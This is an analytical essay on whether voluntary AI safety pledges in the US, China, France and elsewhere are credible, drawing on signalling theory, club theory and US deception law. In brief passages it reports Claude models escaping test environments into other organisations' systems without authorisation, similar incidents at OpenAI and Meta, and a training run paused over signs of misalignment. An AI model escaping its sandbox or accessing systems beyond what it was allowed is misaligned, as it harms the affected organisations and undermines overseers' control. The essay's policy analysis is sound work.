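# What makes a voluntary AI safety pledge credible across different legal and political systems

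## The pledges, the companies and the countries they answer to

A voluntary AI safety pledge is a public promise about safety that no law required the company to make. Since 2023, most of the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, have made at least one, usually as a group and with a government involved. American, Chinese, French, Korean and Emirati companies have made similar promises, but different courts hear claims against them, different owners can dismiss their directors, and different newspapers write about them. These differences matter to anyone deciding how far to rely on a pledge, such as a foreign regulator, a customer, or a rival that would slow down if it believed the others would too.

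### The White House accord of 2026

The newest pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, the chip maker Nvidia, and Elon Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The title is grander than the contents, since "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*) and the document runs to fewer than 400 words by New Vision's count (2026, *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?*).

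Most of those words go to four "layers" of controls and audits, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out in order:

1. Internal controls. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as they should, during training and after release, with particular attention to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical threats. It also makes sure that its models do not break into technical systems in unintended ways.
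2. An internal team, which checks that those controls work and that someone fixes the problems.
3. An external auditor, meaning an outside body that makes the same check independently.
4. An independent committee of the company's board of directors, which receives reports from everyone above and sees that repairs happen.

Recent incidents prompted the line about breaking into systems. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

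Layers two to four all depend on layer one. The internal team and the auditor check whether the controls work as intended, but the company decides what the controls are meant to do, so a company with weak controls that worked as designed would pass. None of the four layers includes publication, and the auditor's findings go to a committee of the board.

The accord's wording is also weak, because in Mascellino's account companies "should" establish the four layers. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a story by the Indian news agency ANI that Webindia123 published, uses "must" and "mandates", but only in the reporter's own words. The firmest language it quotes comes at the end, where the signatories declare that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not a law requires it. Anyone who accuses a company of breaking the accord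 will probably have to start from that sentence, because "should" expresses a recommendation.

Officials oversee the accord, but it gives them no way to punish a company that breaks it. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism in the announcement, and "morally binding" was Trump's own description. Asked about misuse, Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with it. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading claims by businesses. Five days later he put the FTC's chairman and the director of national intelligence in charge of a new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, according to Ruberry (2026) in *Trump unveils AI task force*. The task force soon told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not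 be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

Who drafted the pact also matters. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) cites a source who said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) collects reports that he then drafted it. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign. A text that one signatory writes in a week and five competitors then accept is likely to contain terms that all six find acceptable.

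### The dates that came in December

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December 2026, when the task force and the six companies agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them from the White House statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" for the board committee to have met to review compliance. The December roadmaps are to cover cybersecurity and biosecurity, according to The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026).

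Several promises still have no date. Two that Faisal (2026) identifies in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* are finishing an audit and putting the safeguards fully into practice. The accord's promise to fix whatever the auditors find is also undated, and nobody has defined the "critical areas" that the controls are meant to watch. The dated promises are mostly about appointing people and writing plans, while the undated ones are about results, so a company could meet every deadline before its auditor has started work.

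Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the view of Semafor, the news site that broke the story, that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". That is fair up to a point. Journalists had no such check available in October, but on 1 January 2027 they can ask six companies to name their auditors, and any company without one will have missed a date it agreed to in public.

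### Three earlier pledges

The first of the big group pledges also came from the White House, under a different president. On 21 July 2023 Joe Biden convened Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to announce eight promises, which the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records. The companies would:

- test their systems for security before release, partly through independent experts;
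- share information about risks with each other, governments and researchers;
- protect unreleased model weights (the trained parameters that make up a model) from theft;
- help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities;
- develop ways to mark AI-generated content, such as watermarks;
- report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do;
- research the risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
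- build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, from cancer to climate change.

The last commitment is so vague that it is hard to see how anyone could break it. The others are more definite, but the independent experts were there to test models, and the fact sheet named nobody to check whether the companies kept their word. Biden's officials presented the pledge as a first step, to be followed by an executive order and legislation. Biden issued the order, but Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) recounts that Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office. That ended any support the order had given the companies' promises.

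The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea convened the summit in Seoul in May 2024 that produced the second pledge, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The pledge had sixteen initial signatories. All seven companies from the 2023 White House list signed, and so did IBM and xAI from the United States, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France.

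A safety framework is a published document in which a company states which dangers it tests for and what it will do at each level of danger. Under the Seoul text, a company first sets thresholds, the points at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. It tests its models to see how close they are to those points. It describes in advance the measures that would keep the risk below them, such as changing how the model behaves or guarding its weights more tightly. It also commits to a procedure to follow if a model reaches a threshold anyway. For example, a company might set its threshold at a model that could walk a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. If tests showed a new model could do that, the company would add safeguards, test again, and release the model only if the remaining risk had fallen below the threshold.

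In clause IV, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot bring the risk below the threshold. This is a pause pledge, and it is the most demanding commitment in the four texts. But each company sets its own threshold (with "input" from its home government and others "as appropriate"), runs the tests and judges whether the safeguards are adequate. The signatories may also change their approach if they publicly explain why.

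Clause VIII of the Seoul text has each company explain "how, if at all," governments, academics and others take part in assessing its risks and its adherence to its own framework. A company could satisfy this clause by explaining that no outsiders take part. But the text also set a deadline for publishing the frameworks, so outsiders could at least count which companies had done so, and several groups have since built scorecards on that basis.

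The third pledge is the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), which seventeen companies signed in December 2024. The signatories include Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Zhipu and DeepSeek, as well as China Mobile and an AI subsidiary of China Telecom, which both belong to state-owned groups. The alliance is an industry consortium, but it works under the guidance of China's industry ministry, and a think tank inside that ministry announced the commitments (Singer, 2025, *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*). The signatories submit themselves to "the oversight of all stakeholders" but do not name any specific stakeholder.

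Singer gives a reason to take the Chinese text seriously despite its vagueness. In 2019 and 2020, working groups of the same alliance produced recommendations and an industry pledge, and these became the basis for binding Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that signs the alliance's promises may therefore be agreeing to an early version of future law. The 2026 accord also states that "it may make sense to codify these steps", but it has no comparable record of pledges leading to binding rules.

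### Seoul and the Chinese text, clause by clause

Singer found the two 2024 texts strikingly similar, sometimes identical in wording, and thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one. The texts support this view well on some subjects but poorly on one.

**Testing.** Signatories to both the Seoul and the Chinese commitments promise red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to see what it can be made to do. Under Seoul's clause I, signatories assess risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training, and they take account of outside evaluations. Their red-teaming targets severe and novel threats. The Chinese Commitment II usefully adds testing before each update as well as each release, but its priorities are general reasoning and reliability in fields such as education, healthcare, finance and law. A Chinese signatory could therefore keep its promise by testing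 for failures such as bad medical advice, without ever testing whether the model helps with weapons.

**Transparency.** Under Commitment V, the Chinese companies disclose their safety measures and tell the public about a model's abilities, limits and risks through model documentation or service agreements. The Seoul signatories go further by promising to report publicly on how they carry out the commitments themselves. However, they may withhold anything that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. They should still share what they withhold with trusted parties, including their home governments.

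The Chinese text is more concrete about internal organisation. Under Commitment I, each company promises to designate a leader responsible for AI safety and set up a specialised team. Seoul's clause VI is looser, referring to governance frameworks, roles and "sufficient resources". The Chinese companies also promise more on protecting data and infrastructure, and they promise suitable safety measures for open-source releases, where several of them compete hard.

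The texts differ on whether companies promise to stop. The Chinese companies undertake to define "realistic safety risk baselines", but their pledge has no counterpart to Seoul's clause IV and requires nothing if a model crosses a baseline. Singer suggests that red lines looked too restrictive at a time when Beijing wanted to show that it was embracing AI. Another guess is that companies saw little point in promising a ministry's alliance that they would stop something the ministry could stop itself.

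The texts agree on promises that are fairly easy to keep and differ on the hard one, which is to stop work on a dangerous model. A Chinese company that signed only the alliance's text and then pressed on with such a model would break no promise in it, while Zhipu, or any American signatory of Seoul, might well break one by doing the same. Comparing companies by how many promises they break therefore favors those that promised least. The 2026 accord makes comparison harder still, because it has no thresholds and no stopping clause. Four of its signatories promised in Seoul, as did xAI, to stop in extreme cases, but nobody was appointed to check whether they did. In Washington they promised to appoint a checker, without agreeing on the limit it should enforce.

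### What makes a pledge credible

A pledge is credible when it gives an outsider good reason to expect the company to keep it when keeping it is costly.

Any of the six companies can hire an auditor for a sum it will hardly notice, so outsiders will learn little from the hiring about what the company would do if that auditor advised it to hold back a finished model. Holding back the model could cost far more. The day after the signing, Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors. A delay of a few months could put a good deal of that at risk.

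A credible pledge is different from a sincere one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has publicly called for slower development, and he may mean it. But chief executives can leave, be overruled by their boards, or change their minds within months. Conversely, a company that signed purely for publicity could still make a credible pledge if breaking it would hurt it more than keeping it.

A credible pledge is not necessarily a good one, meaning one that would make people safer if kept. A promise to test every model on school examinations before release could be perfectly believable and do nothing about pathogens. Seoul's clause IV has the opposite problem, because its content is good but it is doubtful that anyone would keep it. A strong text does not mean that the company can be trusted, though readers easily draw that conclusion.

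A pledge's credibility also depends on who is judging it. Officials at China's industry ministry may have excellent reasons to believe a promise from Alibaba, because they can check whether the company keeps it and put pressure on the company if it doesn't, while a reader in Berlin can do neither. Similarly, American officials who see a model before its release are better placed to judge a company's promises than the public, which sees the model only afterwards.

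### Four ways in which countries differ

Corporate law determines who can hold a company's directors to a promise, and whether it must have directors. The accord's fourth layer relies on a board with an independent committee. But Mistral AI is a French simplified joint-stock company, which must have a board of directors only if its own articles create one.

State influence is easiest to see in China, where a ministry guides the body that wrote the pledge, but it also exists in the United States. In May 2026, people at leading American AI companies told Axios that they were cooperating with the White House. Axios attributed this partly to a wish to avoid "more draconian steps". A government with such influence over a company can press it to keep a pledge or to drop one.

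Press freedom determines whether anyone hears about a broken promise. On the day of the accord, *The New York Times*, citing internal emails, reported that OpenAI had ignored staff warnings about security months before its models broke into outside systems. An editor in China with similar emails from a leading Chinese developer would have to get the story past the censors.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, bars large developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. Whistleblower protections like this usually cover dangers to the public and breaches of law, so they may not cover an employee who reveals only that the company has quietly dropped a voluntary pledge.

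The table lists the main developers and counts only each pledge's first signatories, since some pledges gained more later. A public benefit corporation is an American company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' profit.

| Developer | Country | Legal form | Main owners | Pledges signed at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | Public benefit corporation | OpenAI Foundation (a non-profit, which controls it), Microsoft, other investors, staff | White House 2023, Seoul, White House 2026 |
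| Anthropic | US | Public benefit corporation | Founders, staff, investors including Amazon and Google | White House 2023, Seoul, White House 2026 |
| Google | US | Subsidiary of Alphabet, a listed corporation | Public shareholders, with extra votes for the founders | White House 2023, Seoul, White House 2026 |
| Meta | US | Listed corporation | Public shareholders; Zuckerberg controls the vote | White House 2023, Seoul, White House 2026 |
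| xAI | US | Part of SpaceX | Elon Musk (in control), other investors | Seoul, White House 2026 |
| Nvidia | US | Listed corporation | Public shareholders | White House 2026 |
| Microsoft; Amazon | US | Listed corporations | Public shareholders | White House 2023, Seoul |
| Mistral AI | France | Simplified joint-stock company | Founders, venture funds, the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML | Seoul |
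| Alibaba | China | Cayman Islands company listed in New York and Hong Kong | Public shareholders | Chinese commitments 2024 |
| DeepSeek | China | Limited company | Founder Liang Wenfeng (in control) | Chinese commitments 2024 |
| Zhipu | China | Joint-stock company listed in Hong Kong | Founders, public shareholders, state-backed funds | Seoul, Chinese commitments 2024 |
| Moonshot AI | China | Private company | Founders, investors including Alibaba | None |
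| China Mobile | China | State-owned group | The Chinese state | Chinese commitments 2024 |

Mistral AI is the only company from the European Union on any of the four lists, though developers that sell in the EU also face the EU's Code of Practice, which is backed by law. The country column simplifies which countries a company answers to. Alibaba, for example, runs its business from Hangzhou under Chinese regulators, but its parent company is registered in the Caribbean and listed in New York. An investor whom it misled about safety might therefore have a claim in an American court that a Chinese user would not have.

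## Theory: when a company's promise should be believed

A right to sue is one reason to expect a company to keep its word, because it makes breaking a promise expensive. Another is evidence that the company was sincere when it made the promise. Economists and political scientists have studied both for fifty years, mostly in job applicants, governments and polluting factories, and much of what they found applies to AI companies.

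### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement that is as easy to make insincerely as sincerely. A company will announce that it takes safety seriously whether or not it does, so the announcement should not change anyone's mind about how much the company cares about safety.

A costly signal is an act that would cost an insincere company more than a sincere one. The idea goes back to *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), which examines how employers can tell good workers from bad ones before hiring them. In its example, weaker workers are worth 1 to an employer and stronger workers are worth 2. Schooling does not change what anyone is worth, but each unit costs the weaker workers 1, in money and effort, and the stronger workers only ½. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y* units of schooling and 1 to everyone else. A weaker worker who gets the schooling ends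 up with 2 − *y*, which is less than 1 if *y* is above 1. A stronger worker ends up with 2 − *y*/2, which is more than 1 if *y* is below 2. So if the employer sets *y* between 1 and 2, only the stronger workers get the schooling, and the employer can tell the groups apart. If *y* is below 1, everyone gets the schooling and the employer learns nothing.

A promise is more believable when a careless company would lose more by making it than a careful one would. The total expense matters much less. If an audit costs every company $10 million and brings every company the same benefit, they will all buy it or none will, so buying it doesn't show which companies are careful. It does so only if a company with weak controls has something extra to lose, such as when a damning report would be published. Since the 2026 accord does not require publication, a careless signatory risks little more than a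 careful one. The 2023 paper *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* turns this idea into a test for AI companies' signals: how hard is it to send the signal without doing what it stands for?

Spence also distinguished signals, which a person can change, from "indices", which a person cannot. A company's home country is close to an index. Foreign readers will judge the company partly by its country, and the company can do little about that, although listing its shares abroad may put it partly under another country's law.

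Employers find out how good their workers are some time after hiring them, and correct their beliefs. Outsiders judging a company's pledge to pause AI development get no such evidence until a model reaches the threshold that triggers the pause. Until then, some people can trust the pledge and others can be cynical about it for years, with no evidence to show who is right.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

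*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways a government can show that it is serious. It can tie its hands by creating a penalty that it will suffer only if it fails to follow through, such as the anger of voters who heard the promise. Or it can sink costs by paying up front, for example to mobilise troops.

The December 2026 deadlines are an AI example of tying hands, since agreeing to them required almost nothing of the six companies and missing one would be a public embarrassment. OpenAI provided an example of sunk costs in August 2026. Heath (2026) reported in *Will Anthropic slow down?* that OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward) was on hold while the company studied signs of misalignment. OpenAI also said that its expanded monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the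 models it was monitoring, and it cannot recover that computing whatever it does next.

Both methods have a weakness. A company that ties its own hands can often reverse the commitment later. Anthropic did so in February 2026, when it replaced its 2023 pause pledge with goals that it grades itself against, according to the newsletter Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Sunk costs have already been spent when a company is tempted to break its promise, so they give it no reason to keep it. They are only evidence of what the company intended when it paid them.

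Even that evidence can fail. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) shows why in its study of how the United States could reassure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A state that planned to attack later would gain more from calm now than a peaceful state would, so it would be willing to do at least as much to look peaceful. Something similar could happen among companies. A company that secretly meant to race ahead might gain more than an honest one from rivals who believed it would pause, and might pay for a large monitoring programme to convince them.

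In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) noticed that Fearon's two methods differ both in whether the cost falls now or later and in whether it depends on what the sender does. These can vary separately, which gives four combinations, and Quek called the two that Fearon left out installment costs and reducible costs. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023).

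| Mechanism | When the cost falls | Depends on later conduct? | An AI example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes | Public commitments to test models |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, the sender can win some of it back | Investment in models that are easier to interpret |

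CSET's main addition was to treat companies as senders of signals in their own right. One of its case studies compares OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI published a system card (a document on the model's tests, risks and safeguards) alongside GPT-4, while Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released something similar. CSET thought the delay made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible because the company gave up revenue. That seems right up to a point, since a company that cared only about revenue would have been less willing to wait. But outsiders could not see how close Claude was to being ready, so they could not tell how much revenue Anthropic gave up. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* also warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments, or from companies in other countries.

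Quek also ran experiments on how credible people find each kind of signal. For three of the four, a low-cost signal was no more credible than a free one, and credibility jumped only when the cost was high. Reducible costs improved credibility even when they were low. The experiments measured what people believed, not whether those beliefs were correct. Quek also designed the theory for states.

The result for reducible costs makes one of Patell and Guest's proposals more interesting. They suggest that a state could place assets in escrow, then recover them if it kept its commitment or forfeit them if it didn't. An AI company could do the same with a few billion dollars, but none of the four pledges includes anything like this.

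### What a signature is worth

A hypothetical example shows how much a signature should change an outsider's mind. In a group of 100 sincere and 100 insincere companies, a company chosen at random has a 50% chance of being sincere.

Suppose a code is easy to sign, and 90 of the sincere companies and 80 of the insincere ones sign it. Of the 170 signatories, 90 are sincere, so a signature raises the chance that a company is sincere from 50% to only 53%. Now suppose the code contains terms an insincere company would hate, such as surprise inspections with published results, and 60 sincere companies and 10 insincere ones sign. Then 60 of the 70 signatories, or 86%, are sincere. Fewer sincere companies sign the tougher code, but a signature on it is much better evidence of sincerity.

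The strength of a signature as evidence depends on the ratio between the rates at which sincere and insincere companies sign, which is barely above 1 for the easy code and 6 for the tough one. If a government asks every company to sign, and 99% of the sincere ones and 98% of the insincere ones do, the ratio is almost exactly 1 and a signature is nearly worthless as evidence of sincerity. The 2026 accord probably comes close to this, since its terms were vague and the president asked companies in person to sign. Companies that sign the same pledge can also behave very differently afterward. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) gave signatories of the 2023 White House commitments scores from 13% to 83% for keeping them.

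When nearly every company signs, a refusal can be more informative than a signature. In the last example, one sincere company and two insincere ones refuse, so a company that refuses has a one-in-three chance of being sincere. Real refusals are harder to interpret, since a company that takes promises seriously may also refuse if it doubts it could keep this one.

Whether to believe a pledge also depends on how likely the company was to be sincere before it signed. If its record suggests only a 10% chance, signing the easy code raises that to 11%, and signing the tough code raises it to 40%. A company with a bad reputation therefore needs to sign a much tougher code, or several of them, before an outsider should believe it.

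### When keeping a promise pays

Joining a code and obeying it are separate decisions, as Prakash and Potoski, in *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, point out about companies that sign environmental codes. For the second decision, intentions matter less than incentives. A company that cares only about its own interests will keep a promise when:

**gain from breaking it < chance that someone sees the breach × chance that a sanction follows × size of the loss**

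A sanction here is anything that hurts the company because it broke the promise, such as a fine, a boycott or the dismissal of its chief executive. The second probability is how likely a sanction is once someone has seen the breach.

In two invented countries, a company would gain 100 by breaking its promise and lose 1,000 if sanctioned. Country A has an active press and slow, uncertain courts. Country B has a tame press and a government that punishes quickly when it learns of a violation. The last two rows of the table cover a promise that outsiders can test themselves, which raises the chance of detecting a violation to 0.9 in both countries.

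| Promise | Chance of being seen | Chance of a sanction | Expected loss | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal, Country A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 200 | Keeps it |
| Internal, Country B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 80 | Breaks it |
| Testable, Country A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 360 | Keeps it |
| Testable, Country B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 720 | Keeps it |

An internal promise might be to give the safety team a fixed share of the company's computing, while a testable one might be that an open-weight model, which anyone can download, will refuse to help make a pathogen. Country B punishes broken promises twice as reliably as Country A, yet its companies break the internal promise because hardly anyone would find out. For the testable promise the order reverses, and the company in Country B has the stronger reason to keep its word. So there may be no general answer to which country's companies are more credible.

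The four differences between countries affect different parts of the formula, and state influence can change every term. Press freedom and whistleblower protection mainly raise the chance that someone sees a breach, though press coverage also makes a sanction more likely by making the breach harder to ignore. Corporate law affects the chance of a sanction because it determines who can sue or remove the directors. It can also reduce the gain from breaking a promise if directors have to weigh a public purpose against profit.

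A government with power over a company can make sanctions more likely and more severe. In early 2026, the US Department of Defense designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and cut commercial ties with it (Drew, *Anthropic Has a Strong Legal Case Against Trump's DoD*, 2026). In June, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI at first released its GPT-5.6 models only to customers the government had vetted, although the company said this process should not become the long-term default (RANE, *From Laissez Faire to Licensing*, 2026). A government that can hold back a release could also make a company keep a pledge to pause.

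A government that can punish a company for breaking a pledge can also punish it for keeping one. Suppose that the government of Country B wants a model released and would make the company pay 1,000 for withholding it. The gain from breaking the pledge rises from 100 to 1,100, well above the expected loss of 720. The expected loss also collapses, because the government that would have punished the breach is now demanding it. In the United States as much as in China, outsiders who trust a pledge because a powerful state backs it are therefore relying on that state to keep wanting the company to honor it.

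A credible promise can lose its credibility over time, even where no government interferes. Patell and Guest describe two ways this can happen to states, and both also apply to companies. In a "power shift", the gain from breaking a promise outgrows any penalty fixed in advance. In Country A, raising the gain from 100 to 250 is enough to break the internal promise. In a "type shift", the people in charge change, or change their minds, so evidence of current intentions doesn't show what later intentions will be. A power shift seems more likely for AI companies because their models and valuations grow quickly.

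Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish their leaders for breaking a promise to foreign adversaries, particularly if America seemed to benefit. Similarly, if a company, American or Chinese, drops a pause pledge and explains that it had to stay ahead of foreign rivals, its home audience may well approve. This is especially likely with pause pledges because much of their benefit goes to people in other countries.

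### Codes as clubs

Most AI pledges are group codes, not the single-company promises discussed so far. Potoski and Prakash (2013), in *Green Clubs*, explain such codes with the economic theory of clubs. The theory covers goods, such as a golf course, that members can share without using them up and can keep non-members from using. In a voluntary environmental code, the shared good is a reputation. Members accept the costs of polluting less, and in return customers, regulators and campaigners think better of them than of non-members.

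A club's reputation is worth having only if its rules support it. Potoski and Prakash divide these rules into club standards, which set what members must do, and "swords" (outside audits, disclosure and sanctions), which stop them from shirking. Stricter standards make membership mean more but deter some companies. Lax standards attract more members, which makes the club better known, but if everyone joins, membership no longer identifies the leaders.

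The environmental standard ISO 14001 shows how a club can produce a costly signal. Potoski and Prakash's *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* cites costs of $25,000 to over $100,000 per facility for setting up the required management system and having an outsider audit it. More importantly, an auditor may uncover violations of the law, so joining is riskier for a factory that has committed them. Spence's argument depends on this kind of difference between those who send the signal honestly and those who would fake it. The evidence on whether such codes improve behaviour varies from code to code.

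By these standards, the AI pledges are weak. The 2026 accord's only means of enforcement is the audit, while the Seoul and Chinese commitments rely mainly on disclosure.

Governments organised or guided all of these pledges, and a government has its own reasons to want many companies to sign. *Government Clubs*, by Coglianese and Nash, found a tension between attracting members and upholding standards in the US Environmental Protection Agency's voluntary programmes. A less charitable explanation for weak codes is that companies create them to head off regulation, and Potoski and Prakash consider this plausible in some cases. They add that such a code can later become serious, so its origins alone don't determine its worth.

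A club must also convince outsiders that it will not quietly relax its rules once it has a good reputation. ISO requires approval from two-thirds of the members who helped to develop a standard, and three-quarters of all voting members, before it adopts or changes one. A safety framework lacks this protection if the company can rewrite it alone.

Tremblay-Boire, Prakash and Gugerty argue in *Regulation by Reputation* that outsiders should judge codes of conduct for charities together with the public law around them, because a code may need less monitoring of its own where the law already provides for monitoring. The same AI pledge could therefore be adequate in a country whose law provides for monitoring but inadequate in one whose law doesn't.

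Potoski and Prakash add that membership is worth most to companies with few other ways of showing good conduct. If foreign customers do not trust Chinese courts or newspapers to expose a broken promise, a well-meaning Chinese developer has more to gain than an American one from joining a strict international code with outside inspectors.

### Objections to the calculation

Companies do not always calculate whether to keep a promise. Some executives keep promises because they believe in them. Staff may threaten to leave if the company breaks its word, and engineers who have run a safety test before every release for three years may continue out of habit. An analyst could count guilt or resignations as losses in the formula, but if hidden losses can always be added after the fact, the formula will fit any kept promise and cannot predict which promises will be kept. It works better as a test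 of what outsiders can rely on when they know nothing about a company's motives, though it will then be too pessimistic about some companies.

It will also be too optimistic about others. Potoski and Prakash note that companies sometimes break a code's rules because they are unable to follow them, and no penalty can fix that. This matters a lot for AI because, as Patell and Guest write, making a model reliably refuse certain requests is an unsolved technical problem. A company could break such a promise even if it made the promise sincerely and would be ruined for breaking it.

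Finally, changing one term of the formula usually changes the others. Suppose Country A doubles the loss for breaking the internal promise to 2,000, hoping to raise the expected loss from 200 to 400. Companies then have more reason to hide breaches by writing less down or letting fewer employees see the test results. If that cuts the chance of detection from 0.5 to 0.2, the expected loss falls to 160, and the heavier penalty has made the promise less credible.

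## Legal texts: when breaking a pledge can be punished

None of the four group pledges carries a penalty, so punishing a company for breaking one requires a separate law. In the United States, the main candidate is deception law, which punishes businesses for misleading the public, including about voluntary promises. California, New York and the European Union have also passed AI laws that make parts of a company's safety framework legally binding.

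Suppose a developer states in its published framework that it tests every new model before release for whether it can help someone make a biological weapon. A rival is about to launch, so the developer releases its next model without the test, and nobody gets hurt. Whether anyone can punish the company depends on where it does business, and often on how it worded the statement.

### Deception law in the United States

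Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under a policy statement from 1983, the FTC treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably, and if it is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. For the untested model, a case would go roughly like this:

1. The FTC finds a statement. The sentence in the framework would do, and so might an advertisement or a chief executive's post.
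2. It compares the statement with what the company did, using documents it can demand from the company. "We test every new model" became false on the day the company released one untested.
3. It asks what a reasonable customer would have understood. Here there is little room for argument, because "every" has no exceptions.
4. It shows that the claim was material. The FTC presumes this for express claims, but the company can try to prove otherwise.

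The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. It has brought many cases against companies that broke their own privacy policies, often policies that no federal law required them to publish. These cases are the closest precedent for an AI pledge.

Materiality is the difficult part because deception law protects people who buy or use a product, while a test for biological weapons mainly protects other people, many of whom will never use the chatbot. The FTC would have to argue that customers care about the test too. Some business customers probably do, but a company could reply that people choose a model for its price and abilities.

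The federal penalty also comes late, because the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. Instead, it obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over broken privacy promises and paid $5 billion for violating it in 2019, a very long delay by the standards of AI development.

State law can work faster. Every state has a consumer protection law, and many let the attorney general seek penalties for a first offence. California's unfair competition law covers any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Judges have some freedom in how they count violations. If a judge counted one for each of a million Californians who had read a false claim, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 billion. Private plaintiffs can sue only if they have lost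 money or property, and only for an injunction or their money back.

A company's best defence is often that its statement was too vague to be false. Lawyers call a claim like "We take safety seriously" puffery, and courts treat statements of ideals similarly. After Hewlett-Packard's chief executive resigned for breaking the company's ethics code, shareholders argued that the code had misled them. A federal appeals court rejected this in 2017 because such codes are "inherently aspirational". That was a securities case, but courts draw much the same distinction between vague and specific statements in consumer cases. Nike made more specific statements when it answered critics of its suppliers, including that the factories followed local wage laws. An activist sued under California's unfair competition law, and in 2002 the state's Supreme Court let the case go ahead. Nike settled for $1.5 million,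 so no court decided whether the statements were false.

By this standard, the 2026 accord is a weak basis for a lawsuit because it recommends controls without defining them. The December deadlines are a much stronger basis, because whether a company had hired an external auditor by 31 December is a yes-or-no question. Seoul's clause IV falls in between. Its wording, "commit not to develop or deploy", is firm, but a prosecutor would have to show that the model had crossed a threshold the company chose, probably using the company's own tests.

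Deception law gives companies a reason to promise less or to promise vaguely. Anthropic reduced its legal exposure, whatever its motive, when it replaced its pause pledge with goals that it grades itself against. Deception law also allows a company to withdraw a promise openly. In 2004 the FTC charged Gateway Learning, an educational publisher, after it loosened its privacy policy and applied the new version to data it had gathered under the old one. The FTC objected to the retroactive application. A developer that announces today that it no longer tests for biological weapons and releases an untested model next month has probably not deceived anyone.

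### The inquiries and suits of 2026

Inquiries and lawsuits against leading AI developers multiplied in the second half of 2026, after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into outside systems. Most of these cases are too recent to have led to a ruling.

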